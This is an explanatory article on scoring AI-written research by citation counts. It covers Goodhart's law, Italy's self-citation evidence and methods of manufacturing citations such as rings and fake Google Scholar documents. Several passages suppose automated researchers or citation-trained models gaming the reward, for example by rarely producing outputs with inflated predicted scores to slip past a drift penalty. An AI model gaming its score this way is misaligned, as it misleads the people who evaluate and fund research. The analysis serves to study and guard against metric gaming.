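# Gaming citation counts when they are used to score AI-written research

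## What does it mean to score AI-written research by its citations?

A paper's citation count is the number of documents that cite it, usually in a reference list at the end. Universities and funders have long used these counts as a rough sign of how much research mattered. AI systems now write research papers, and several groups have proposed using citations to judge what those systems produce. Citation counts are one kind of uptake metric, meaning any count of how much later work or attention a piece of research receives, such as downloads, upvotes or mentions.

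### What a citation count adds up

Authors cite to give credit, to support a claim, to criticise, or because papers on a subject are expected to mention certain standard works. A citation that criticises a paper raises its count as much as one that builds on it. *How and Why do Researchers Reference Data?* (2023) divides the motives into scientific ones, such as giving background or setting up a comparison, and tactical ones. It also reports a survey in which strategic reasons influenced citation decisions more often than the author's familiarity with the cited work or opinion of its quality. The review *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) summarises a study in which the most common reasons were general background (37.3%), conceptual ideas (31.0%) and methods and data (13.4%). If those shares are typical, only about one citation in seven is made because somebody used a paper's methods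 or data.

Citation counts for single papers can also be combined into a score for a person. In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, proposed the h-index, the largest number h such that an author has h papers with at least h citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations but there are not five with at least five. Another thousand citations to the top paper would leave h at 4, while five more citations, one to the fourth paper and four to the fifth, would raise it to 5. Hirsch noted that scientists who wanted to raise their h by citing themselves would aim at papers just below the threshold. He also warned that a single number gives only a rough picture of a career, and that people in unfashionable areas will not reach the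 highest values. Even so, *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis* reports that studies have found a positive correlation between the h-index and other scientists' evaluations of research quality.

A paper's citation count depends on which index is used. Google Scholar crawls the web and counts references from almost anything that looks like a scholarly document, including theses and preprints (papers posted publicly before, or without, peer review). Curated indexes, such as Scopus and Web of Science, count only references from journals and conference proceedings that their staff have selected. The same paper therefore usually has more citations on Google Scholar. This broader coverage is useful for AI research because much of the field's work appears first as preprints, and some of it is never published elsewhere. However, it also means that Google Scholar counts citations from documents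 that nobody has vetted.

### Why AI-written research is hard to score

An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out most or all of a research project, from the question to the written paper. Such systems are already cheap and fast. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments through June 2026, puts the cost of a paper from one early system, The AI Scientist, at roughly $15. It also describes another system, FARS, that produced 100 papers in a 228-hour run. That is one paper every 2.3 hours, less time than a referee may spend on one careful review.

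Expert opinion also changes over time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes an experiment in which scientists rated research ideas on more than one occasion, including a control idea that stayed the same throughout. Their ratings of that idea drifted, even though the relative weight they gave to qualities such as clarity and applicability held steady.

The natural substitute is to have AI models review the papers. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, had three models score 75 machine-written papers from 1 to 5. The 15 papers from FARS averaged between 2.14 and 2.47, and the 60 from four competing systems between 1.00 and 1.87. The authors conclude that such panels are scalable and consistent, but three models can also agree because they miss the same flaws.

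Comparisons with human reviewers have been less encouraging. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of an AI reviewer from the company Sakana AI with the human reviewers' average on a sample of papers from ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The correlation was 0.161, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation between a single human reviewer and the average of the others was 0.412. The AI reviewer dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better, though Kong and colleagues still describe automated reviews as prone to leniency and manipulation.

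A reviewer who sees only the paper can also miss problems in the code and data behind it. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites AstaBench, a suite of tests for research agents. In 16% of its checks on individual requirements, the written report appeared to meet the requirement, but the system's code or files contradicted it. On another benchmark, a coding agent's results relied on synthetic or placeholder data in eight out of ten tasks.

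Some research can be graded by a test, with little need for a reviewer. If the task is to train a model that predicts well, a grader can compare the model's predictions with data the system had no access to. Much AI safety research has no such test. A conceptual paper might argue that a certain training method would leave an AI system willing to deceive its overseers. An interpretability paper, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, might claim that some pattern of activity inside the model represents a particular concept. Neither claim can be checked against an answer key, and experts can disagree about what would count as confirmation.

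### The case for counting uptake

Uptake metrics avoid most of these difficulties, at least in principle. The counts are already in public databases and cost almost nothing to collect. They can also pool the judgement of hundreds of people, while peer review usually pools three or four. Judging by the 0.412 correlation among human reviewers, a panel that small is noisy.

Citations also arise without anyone asking for them. A researcher who builds on a method commits months of her own work to it, which is a stronger endorsement than a score on a form. This seems to work even where there is no answer key. If an idea in conceptual safety research is confused, the people who try to extend it should eventually notice and drop it, and the citations should dwindle. Individual researchers will often cite a paper for poor reasons, but these may average out over a large enough number of citers, provided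 that they act independently of one another. The argument depends heavily on that independence, and it fits best the minority of citations that record actual use.

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) make a modest case for using citations. They call them an imperfect but scalable signal of how strongly later work takes up a contribution.

The most obvious drawback of scoring by citations is that a good paper may take years to collect them, and an automated researcher can write hundreds more papers in that time. Proposals to use citations for AI-written research have therefore involved either predicting the count or starting from a date in the past.

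### Predicting citations from the text

Hoepner and colleagues took the first route. They collected 34,646 submissions with reviews from OpenReview, the website many machine-learning conferences use for peer review, and added citation counts for accepted papers. They then trained a small model to pick which of two papers had more citations per month or, in a separate task, the higher review score. Random guessing would be right half the time. Using titles and abstracts, the model picked the more-cited paper 60.8% of the time and the better-reviewed one 50.6% of the time. Hoepner and colleagues conclude that predicting citations is more viable than predicting review scores.

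Part of that gap comes from mixing conferences whose reviewers score papers by different standards. Within ICLR alone, the model reached 64.8% on citations and 59.4% on review scores. Within NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, it reached 60.3% and 58.4%. So within a single conference, citations are only slightly easier to predict than review scores.

Citations are not a better measure of quality than review scores just because they are easier to predict. Across 15,002 accepted papers, citation rates and review scores correlated at only 0.193, which suggests that they mostly measure different things, and Hoepner and colleagues call both imperfect proxies. Their analysis of the trained models also found that certain phrases, such as a claimed speedup over the best existing systems, raised the predicted score. An automated researcher can write such a phrase whether or not the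 speedup is real.

### Judging ideas by what came later

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, started from a date in the past. He had a language model propose research ideas as if it were June 2023, then checked whether anything similar appeared in the following 30 months. One version of the system read papers from before that date and developed ideas from them; the other received only the name of a topic. Each produced 100 ideas across ten AI topics. Software then compared every idea with 27,589 later papers and recorded a match where the texts were close enough. Each matching paper received an impact score:

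impact = 0.6 × (citations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1) + 0.4 × (1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences, otherwise 0)

An idea's own score is the impact of its best match, or zero if nothing matched.

Ideas from the version that read papers scored 0.297 on average, and 81% of them matched at least one later paper. Ideas from the other version averaged 0.119, and 42% had a match. An AI judge rated the same two sets of ideas 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the ideas from the paper-reading version, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower against the later literature (a correlation of −0.29).

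This is a fair argument against relying on an AI judge alone, but it is weaker evidence for using citations. The median idea from the better version scored 0.403, almost exactly what an idea would earn for matching a barely cited paper at a leading conference. A typical high score therefore probably reflects acceptance by peer reviewers far more than citations.

The language model's knowledge ran to December 2023, six months past the supposed cutoff, so it may have seen some of the later papers during training. Jiang calls the six months a safety margin, but they increase the risk of leakage. Both versions used the same model, so leakage doesn't necessarily explain the gap between their scores, though it could have inflated both. The citations in the formula went to other people's papers that resembled the AI's idea, so an original idea that nobody else pursued would score zero. Jiang acknowledges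 and accepts this bias towards conformity.

Zhang and colleagues raise a related objection to AI Idea Bench, a benchmark that judges an idea's feasibility by the citation impact of associated papers. They argue that a famous method may still not suit the step a proposal borrows it for.

### Testing AI models as forecasters

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which research will matter. Each model had no internet access and was given a fixed set of information from before a cutoff date, from which it had to predict something that became known later. Some questions required the model to pick which of four papers from the same conference would have the most citations. Others concerned conference awards, the future work of particular professors, and scores on AI benchmarks. The papers in the citation questions came from ACL and NAACL, two language-processing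 conferences, in 2025, and the correct answers came from Google Scholar.

Models that could use tools to search and analyse the frozen material scored about 10 percentage points higher on citation questions than models that answered directly. The tools made little difference on average to the results on awards. The abstract gives more than 30,000 instances, but the paper's breakdown lists 1,122 questions, 600 of them about citations. The larger figure may count repeated runs.

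Ye and colleagues describe the design as semi-verifiable, because anyone can check a citation count but it is only a proxy for quality, which can't be observed directly. They took their final counts in November 2025, only about four months after ACL met, which makes the proxy weaker. When Hoepner and colleagues compared citations with review scores, they used only papers at least a year old, because early counts vary so much.

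### Describing, ranking and training

None of these three studies scored an automated researcher by the citations its own papers received. Doing so would be simpler. How much trust the result deserves depends on how people use it.

One use of citation scores is to describe a body of work after the fact, for instance to find out whether the AI-written papers of a given year influenced their field. If no money or prestige depends on the answer, the authors have little reason to change their behavior. But when a laboratory ranks five automated researchers by citations per paper and then funds the winner, the developers of all five have a reason to push their counts up.

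When the score is used in training, it also shapes the system itself. Kale and colleagues fitted a reward model (a model trained to predict a score, whose predictions then help train another model) to citation data and used it to steer a generator of research ideas. Training of this kind strengthens whatever raises the predicted count, whether or not it improves the ideas, so the system can learn to game the score without any developer intending it.

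Goodhart's law is that a good measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once people or systems optimise for it. A heavily cited paper is often one that other researchers found useful, at least when nobody is paid for citations. When salaries depend on citations, though, an author can raise her count by doing better work or by arranging for friends to cite her, and the second is usually quicker. Someone who sees only the count cannot tell which she did. Most documented cheating of this kind has benefited people, so the claim that automated researchers would come to do the same is, for now, largely an inference from human behaviour.

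## Why does a citation count lose its meaning once it is a target?

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and citations are open to all of them.

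### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In the simplest case, regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks for noise. Suppose a funder takes the ten most cited papers from a conference. Some are excellent, and some came out just before their subject became fashionable. The ten are probably better than the rest, but not by as much as one would guess from their citations. This happens with every inexact measure, even when nobody cheats.

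Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches scores so high that the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, relates this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Among papers with 5 to 100 citations, a higher count may well indicate more useful work. But a paper with 20,000 citations may be the standard reference for a dataset that people cite out of habit. An evaluator who learned to interpret citation counts from ordinary papers would misjudge it.

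Causal Goodhart occurs when the evaluator's own intervention breaks the link between citations and quality. Good papers tend to attract discussion at conferences, and discussion leads to citations. If a university pays to publicise everything its staff write, their papers get discussed whether or not they are good. Citations rise without any improvement in the research, and the university can no longer use the count to tell which papers are good.

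Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from the evaluator's. In one form, the cobra effect, the evaluator creates the problem by attaching a reward to the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Authors do much the same when they trade citations because their promotion depends on the count. In another form, which Manheim and Garrabrant connect with Campbell's law, the agent already has its own aims and knows how the evaluator will choose. A company that wants its method to become a standard might push up the method's citations before a committee lists the field's most important papers, even though the committee has offered it no reward.

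These mechanisms often occur together. When authors trade citations, for instance, they also add to the noise that the evaluator has to see through.

### The arithmetic of selection

A small model shows how much the extra noise can matter. Let L be the logarithm of a paper's citations, measured from the average, and suppose that

L = Q + A

where Q is the paper's quality and A is everything else, such as topic, timing and the author's fame. Let Q have a variance of 1 and A a variance of 3, and assume that they are independent and normally distributed. The variances add, so L has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between L and Q is their covariance, 1, divided by the product of their standard deviations, 2 × 1, which gives 0.5.

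A paper two standard deviations above average in citations has an L of 4, a level that about one paper in 44 reaches. Quality accounts for a quarter of the variance in L, so on average it accounts for a quarter of the paper's lead. The expected Q is therefore 1, and the expected A is 3. About 12% of papers at this level are of below-average quality.

Suppose next that authors learn to raise A. They chase fashionable topics, promote their papers, and trade or buy citations, and some do much more of this than others. If the variance of A rises to 15, L has a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4, and its correlation with quality falls to 0.25. A paper two standard deviations above the mean now has an L of 8 but an expected Q of only 0.5, and about 30% of papers at that level are below average in quality. A paper needs an L four standard deviations above the mean to have an expected Q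 of 1, and only about one paper in 32,000 reaches that level.

These figures are only illustrative. The starting correlation of 0.5 may be too high, because citation rates correlated only weakly with review scores in Hoepner and colleagues' data.

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, because an evaluator who knows how noisy a measure is can discount it. In the original example, she would divide L by 4 to estimate Q. If she still divided by 4 after the variance of A rose to 15, she would estimate the quality of the paper with L = 8 as 2, four times the true expectation. Dividing by 16 would correct the estimate but leave the ranking of papers unchanged.

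The damage in this model comes from the spread of A, not from its average. If every author doubled her citations, L would rise by the same amount for everyone and nobody's rank would change. Ranks lose their meaning when some authors game the count and others don't, especially when weaker authors do it more. With the variance of A at 15, a correlation of −0.26 between A and Q would reduce the correlation between citations and quality to zero.

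### When extreme counts take over

In the model above, expected quality still rises with citations, but more slowly. Under other assumptions, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a score that is the sum of true value and error. The result depends on heavy-tailed distributions, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

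Their theorem has four conditions:

- The error is independent of the true value.
- The true value has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Roughly, when two such errors add up to something enormous, one of them almost certainly supplied nearly all of it.
- Extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors. Formally, the chance of a true value above a cutoff t, multiplied by t to some power greater than 1, must become negligible next to the chance of an error above t.

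When the error has a heavy enough tail, the expected true value of the items that pass the cutoff approaches the average for all items as the cutoff rises, because each item at the very top got there through one huge error. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true value instead grows without bound if the error has a sufficiently light tail, as a normal distribution does, and true value has no upper limit.

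The theorem's bad result requires error that is heavy-tailed on the scale where it is added to quality. Citation counts are heavily skewed, but that alone does not meet the requirement. If the counts follow a lognormal distribution, their logarithms are normal, and in the model the logarithm of the count is the sum of Q and A. Planted citations could introduce heavy-tailed error because they are added to the raw count. Planting 500 citations to a paper raises its count by 500 whatever its merits, so the raw count becomes earned citations plus planted ones. The theorem's conditions hold if the number planted varies more wildly than the number earned and is unrelated to quality.

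The invented figures below illustrate this for 100,000 papers. The number of papers that pass a cutoff with earned citations falls tenfold each time the cutoff doubles, while the number that pass with planted citations only halves. For simplicity, no paper passes with a mix of earned and planted citations.

| Citation cutoff | Passed on earned citations | Passed on planted citations | Share that earned it |
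|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| 500 | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 5 | 17% |

An evaluator who raised the cutoff to be strict would end up with mostly planted papers. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find that the measure and the goal are even negatively correlated among the top scores when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. They find only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed.

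Light tails are not a guarantee either, because error and quality may not be independent, and Kwa and colleagues concede that in practice they don't seem to be. In one of their examples, only items within one standard deviation of average quality have any error, and it is normally distributed around zero. For citations, this would mean that only middling papers have counts that don't match their quality. At a high enough cutoff, nearly every paper that passed would still be a middling one, because errors that large would be more common than equally high quality.

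### Italy's promotion thresholds

Italy is a useful natural experiment because it gave its professors a citation target at a known date. A 2010 law made a national qualification compulsory for anyone seeking a post as associate or full professor, and the detailed rules followed in June 2012. In the sciences, medicine and engineering, the national evaluation agency calculated each candidate's number of journal articles, number of citations and h-index, with self-citations included. Candidates normally had to beat the threshold on two of these three indicators before a committee of five would decide on their case. In the first round, the thresholds were the medians for people already in the post, so an aspiring full professor had to outscore half of the existing full professors on two indicators.

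Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in national totals. Authors who cite one another as a favour can keep their own self-citation rates low, but if they all work in Italy, the country's citations to itself will rise. Baccini and colleagues therefore defined a country's inwardness as

inwardness = 100 × (country self-citations ÷ all citations to the country's papers)

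where a country self-citation is one in which the citing and cited papers share at least one author country. They calculated it from Scopus data for papers published between 2000 and 2016 in the G10, a group of eleven industrialised countries.

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% in 2000 to 30.73% in 2016, which moved it from sixth place in the group to second. Until 2009 its inwardness had moved in parallel with that of Britain, Germany and France. It grew by 1.82 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, compared with a group average of 1.24, and by 8.29 points between 2008 and 2016, compared with an average of 3.98. Germany had the second-largest increase in the later period, at 5.47 points. Italy also had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields during that period.

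International collaboration also raises inwardness, but Italy's level of collaboration was comparatively low and did not grow unusually fast. Baccini and colleagues had no direct evidence that Italian researchers had not simply narrowed their interests, which would have given them more reason to cite each other. But they thought it implausible that this would happen in most fields at once, in one country, just as the rules changed. The rise in inwardness began around 2010, slightly before the rules took effect. They explained that new citations go to older papers, so a change in citing habits in 2013 shows up in the figures for papers published several years earlier. They concluded that strategic citing was the most likely cause, though they did not observe any citation ring directly.

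Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, criticise both the inwardness measure and the inference drawn from it. When an American paper cites an Italian–American one, the citation counts as an Italian self-citation even if no Italian worked on the citing paper. Inwardness can also rise while self-citations fall, if citations from abroad fall faster. The national totals include researchers outside universities, and scholars in the humanities and social sciences, where candidates faced no citation thresholds. Those subjects were among the 23 fields where Italy's increase was largest, which the thresholds cannot easily explain, though Baccini and colleagues warn that Scopus covers Italian work in those subjects poorly.

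D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, checked a database of the world's most cited scientists and found no significant self-citation problem among the 2,303 Italians in its 2017 list. But their figures also show that 2.08% of those Italians had cited themselves at least as often as everyone else had cited them, compared with between 0.21% and 0.56% in the five other countries they examined. Elite scientists are also a poor group in which to look for gaming, because they could meet the thresholds without it.

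Abramo and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They followed 15,037 professors in fields with citation thresholds and compared 2008–2012 with 2013–2017. After adjusting for factors such as the number of earlier papers, co-authors and breadth of interests, they found that self-citations per paper rose by 9.5%. The increase was 15% among professors who had not yet qualified for promotion, but 3.3% among associate professors who had already qualified for the top rank and so had nothing more to gain from the scheme. This is what one would expect if the incentive were at work, but full professors, who could not be promoted any further, still increased theirs by 9.9%, perhaps partly because they had to pass thresholds to sit on the committees. The study also had no comparison country.

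*Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2019) also found the largest increases among assistant and associate professors and among less-cited scientists. If less-cited scientists tend to do weaker work, this is the harmful case in the arithmetic above, where A and Q are negatively correlated.

Baccini and Petrovich (2023) answered part of the criticism in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, which covered 50 countries and added a narrower count of authors in a country citing their own papers. They also gave all papers two years to collect citations, whatever year they were published. Measured this way, self-citation fell over time in most countries, so the earlier rise in inwardness throughout the G10 was probably due in part to the method. Italy was still one of 12 countries with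 anomalous trends, all of which Baccini and Petrovich link to policies that reward citations. Together, the studies make it likely that the Italian rules changed how professors cited, but it is less certain how much of the rise in inwardness came from the rules.

### When citing oneself is legitimate

Some of the Italian increase in self-citation may have been honest. Researchers build on their own results, and an author who leaves out her earlier work on the same problem may mislead readers about what is new or be accused of self-plagiarism. Abramo and colleagues call a self-citation legitimate when the author credits her own work as she would anyone else's, and illegitimate when the cited paper contributes nothing to the new one. Productive specialists will have more legitimate reasons to cite themselves than most researchers. Among the Italian professors, those at the upper quartile for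 number of recent papers cited themselves about 2.6 times as often per paper as those at the lower quartile, other things being equal.

A citation target can also encourage legitimate self-citation. An author who used to leave out her own relevant papers may start citing them once self-citations count toward her score. Abramo and colleagues could not distinguish this from gaming. They oppose excluding self-citations from evaluations because that would remove about ten existing self-citations for each additional one that might be suspect.

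Strategic self-citation can raise an author's citation count both directly and by attracting citations from other people. Abramo and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Fowler and Aksnes, who estimated that each extra self-citation leads to roughly one more citation from others after a year and roughly three after five years. Authors who frequently cite themselves may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller.

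Estimates of self-citation also depend on whose citations they include. In Fowler and Aksnes's data on Norwegian scientists, self-citations made up 11% of the total when only an author's own citations counted, and 21% when co-authors' citations counted too. Abramo and colleagues checked one Italian researcher with an apparent self-citation rate of 92% and found that her own citations came to less than 25%. A prolific co-author had supplied most of the rest.

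If the 11% figure is roughly right for Italy, a 9.5% rise in self-citations would increase total citations by only about 1%. An average change of that size hardly affects anyone's rank. But 41% of professors did not increase their self-citation rate, while others increased theirs a good deal, and a few extra citations could lift a candidate just below a threshold over it. None of these studies measured whether citations had become a worse guide to quality. Abramo and colleagues also cite earlier work by two of them that found far fewer unproductive scholars won promotion after the reform. The thresholds may have improved selection overall while encouraging some gaming.

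### From professors to automated researchers

The same selection arithmetic applies whenever someone produces many papers and keeps those with the highest counts, even if no people or careers are being selected. Automation makes this selection much harsher. Suppose a laboratory generates 1,000 drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted citations. On average, that draft's prediction will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If predictions have the 0.25 correlation with quality from the gamed example, the draft's expected quality is only about 0.8 standard deviations above average, and about 94% of its lead in predicted citations comes from factors other than quality.

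Causal Goodhart also applies to citation counts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. A reward model fitted to citations, like the one Kale and colleagues built, could likewise learn to favour superficial features of well-cited papers. Gao and colleagues did not expect the models in their experiments to manipulate the measure deliberately, but warned that more capable systems might. Systems have become far more capable since 2022, so those experiments provide little evidence about that risk today.

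Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising a model for drifting too far from its behaviour before training. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average reward by very rarely producing something with an enormous, undeserved reward, while otherwise behaving as before, so that its measured drift stays tiny. An automated researcher that did this would write ordinary papers and occasionally one with a wildly inflated predicted citation count. The two reward models they examined seemed to be light-tailed, but neither was fitted to citations, and raw citation counts could well produce heavier tails.

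The evidence from Italy is harder to apply to AI. The professors wanted promotion, and their response depended partly on what they stood to gain. An automated researcher cannot be promoted, and some of the practices that Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023) review in *Quantitative research assessment*, such as gift authorship, make sense only for people who want credit. However, its developers may have money at stake, or its training may reward the citation count directly. Gaming is reasonable to expect in either case, but the Italian studies do not demonstrate it.

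Human researchers also have reasons to hold back. Abramo and colleagues expect the amount of gaming to depend on the benefits, the effort it takes, the risk of discovery, the penalties and the ethical sense of the community. A professor who pads her reference list may embarrass herself in front of a referee she will meet again. An automated researcher will have comparable restraints only if its training or developers supply them. Copies of a single model would also probably respond to an incentive in much the same way, whereas 41% of Italian professors did not increase their self-citation rate. If the copies all inflated their counts by the same proportion, the ranking among their own papers would stay the same, but comparisons with human authors and more honest systems would no longer be valid.

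## How are citations manufactured, and how has AI changed the cost?

The Italian studies were about professors who changed what they cited in their own papers. People can also write papers purely for the references they contain. Computer programs could generate such papers long before ChatGPT, and the best-known early case dates from 2010.

### Ike Antkare and the arithmetic of a ring

In April 2010, tools that calculate citation scores from Google Scholar data began to list Ike Antkare, a fictional computer scientist whom Cyril Labbé of the University of Grenoble had invented, among the most cited researchers in the world. Labbé explained this that year in the ISSI Newsletter's *Science vs. fraudulence* feature. One of the tools, Scholarometer, listed 102 publications for Antkare and gave him an h-index of 94, which put him 21st. Freud was first with 183, and Einstein was 36th with 84.

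Labbé produced the papers with SCIgen, a program created at MIT to test whether dubious conferences would accept nonsense. It assembles computer-science jargon according to hand-written grammar rules. Labbé modified it to make 100 titles and then 100 papers, each of which cited all 100, including itself. One more document, which cited only real work, connected the set to literature that Google Scholar had already indexed. In theory this gives an h-index of 100, or 99 if a paper's references to itself don't count, so Antkare's 94 was close to the maximum.

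A citation ring is a group of authors or accounts that cite one another to raise their counts, and Antkare's papers were a ring with only one member. If n papers all cite one another, each receives n − 1 citations, so

total citations = n × (n − 1)

h-index = n − 1

If fifty papers each cite the other 49, they produce 2,450 citations and an h-index of 49. This requires earlier papers to cite later ones, which is easy when one program writes them all at once. If the papers come out one at a time and each can cite only earlier ones, the first receives 49 citations, the second 48, and the last none. The total falls by half to 1,225, and the h-index falls to 25 because the 25th paper has 25 citations and the 26th has 24.

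Under either rule, doubling the number of papers roughly quadruples the citations and doubles the h-index. A complete ring of 100 papers has 9,900 citations. An honest author who doubles her output at the same quality can expect only about twice as many citations from other people, so a ring will easily overtake her at large volumes.

Labbé pointed out that he could have used the names of real people, either to promote them or to discredit them.

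### The Granada experiment

Two years later, *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2012) showed that the trick didn't need special software. The researchers wrote a short text, added material from their research group's website, ran it through Google Translate and divided the result into six documents attributed to an invented author. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group, for an expected gain of 774 citations. The work took less than half a day. They put the files on a University of Granada web page on 17 April 2012, and Google Scholar indexed them on 12 May.

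Their later paper, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013), in *The Google Scholar Experiment*, gives the three authors' own scores before and after:

| Researcher | Citations | h-index | Papers with at least 10 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado López-Cózar | 862 → 1,297 | 15 → 17 | 20 → 40 |
| Torres-Salinas | 227 → 416 | 9 → 11 | 7 → 17 |
| Robinson-García | 4 → 29 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 0 |

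The h-indices of the two senior researchers rose by only two, because every paper in the set received the same six citations, and most of these went to papers that were already above the h-index threshold or too far below it to reach it. The count of papers with at least ten citations was much easier to raise. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues noted that someone who targeted only papers near the threshold, as Hirsch had feared, would raise the h-index more with the same number of citations.

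The fake documents raised the citation counts of 47 researchers, including the group's co-authors, who had nothing to do with the experiment. One Spanish journal would have climbed from 20th to 5th among Spanish-language journals if Google had updated its journal rankings at the time. So a sudden gain in suspicious citations is weak evidence that the person who received them arranged it.

The researchers deleted their files on 17 May, but the citations were still on Google Scholar when they published their results twelve days later. Two days after that, Google erased the invented author's records and temporarily took down the three researchers' profiles. It took some weeks longer to remove an earlier trial document that they hadn't mentioned in public, so Google was probably reacting to the publicity rather than detecting the fakes itself.

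### Suspicious profiles among real researchers

Antkare and the Granada documents were demonstrations, so they did not show whether real researchers were benefiting from the same methods. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues looked for such cases in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), which *Scientific Reports* published in 2025.

They first checked whether Google Scholar counts matter to careers. In May 2023 they emailed more than 30,000 faculty members at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities and received 574 responses, although their breakdowns by university and by discipline each add up to only 345. Most respondents who had evaluated candidates for jobs or promotions said they considered citation counts, and over 60% of those who did got the counts mainly from Google Scholar. These percentages are rough, because fewer than 2% of the people contacted responded and they may not be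 typical, but Google Scholar's lead is probably too large to be explained by who replied.

Ibrahim and colleagues then collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles, starting from two of their own and following the lists of co-authors outward. They picked out researchers with at least ten publications and 200 citations whose citations had grown at least tenfold in one year, where that jump made up a quarter or more of their total. This left 1,016 people. A paper that cited one of them usually did so no more than three times, but 114 had received 18 or more citations from a single paper. The team chose five of the worst cases, not counting self-citations, and matched each with someone who had a similar field, career length, and number of publications and citations.

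The five differed from their matches in several ways:

- In the year their citations peaked, 96% of the suspicious authors' citations on Google Scholar were missing from Scopus. For the matched authors the figure was 43%.
- The papers that cited the suspicious authors most did so up to 45 times each. No paper cited a matched author more than 15 times.
- The team examined 50 of the papers that cited the suspicious authors most. In 18 of them, not one of the references to the author appeared in the main text.
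- About 32% of the articles that cited the suspicious authors were no longer available on the servers that had hosted them.

For every 1,000 citations on Google Scholar, a suspicious author had about 40 on Scopus, while a matched author had about 570. Ibrahim and colleagues did not choose the five suspicious authors because their citations were missing from Scopus, so this gap is fairly independent evidence that something was wrong. It is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the five were extreme cases picked from a very large pool.

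Some of the documents are hard to explain innocently. One was three double-spaced pages long and had more than 200 references, 167 of them to the same person, who was not an author. Another researcher was cited exactly 45 times by each of 45 papers, or 2,025 times in one year. Ibrahim and colleagues checked ten papers citing what appears to be this researcher, and all ten listed the same 45 works. If all 45 papers did so, those citations alone would give the researcher an h-index of at least 45. This is almost as efficient as a complete ring, and subtracting self-citations would not reveal it, because the researcher wrote none of the citing papers.

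### Measuring citations that arrive in bulk

Ibrahim and colleagues proposed the c²-index to pick out such patterns. An author's c²-index is the largest number n such that n papers each cite her at least n times. If three papers cite an author 6, 4 and 3 times and all other papers cite her once, her c²-index is 3. The researcher with 45 citations from each of 45 papers has a c²-index of 45.

High values are rare. In a random sample of 900 Google Scholar profiles, 100 from each of nine disciplines, very few authors scored above 10 and the highest score was 25. The five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45. The team also calculated the index for everyone with at least 100 citations in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million papers, and 99% of them scored 12 or less. These scores are probably underestimates, because Microsoft stopped updating the database at the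 end of 2021 and it left out many documents that Google Scholar counts.

Unfortunately, some Nobel laureates also score above 40. A scientist who founds a field may have dozens of papers that others routinely cite together. Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with this by asking what share of an author's citations comes in bulk. For an author with a c²-index of n, they took the percentage of her citations that come from papers citing her at least n times, and multiplied it by the index:

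adjusted c²-index = c²-index × share of citations that arrive in bulk

An author with a c²-index of 40 who received 10% of her citations in bulk would score 4. No Nobel laureate scored above 2, so a laureate with a c²-index of 40 can have received at most 5% of her citations in bulk. Four scientists involved in public scandals over publishing or citations all scored above 5.

| Adjusted c²-index | Researchers at or above it |
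|---|---|
| 2 | 14,441 |
| 3 | 3,525 |
| 4 | 1,161 |
| 5 | 485 |

Ibrahim and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't prove misconduct, and four known cases are too few to show how often the index would flag innocent authors. The index would also miss modest purchases. Suppose an author with 450 ordinary citations, each from a different paper, buys 50 more, ten from each of five papers. Her c²-index is 5, a tenth of her citations arrive in bulk, and her adjusted score is 0.5.

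### An invented author buys 50 citations

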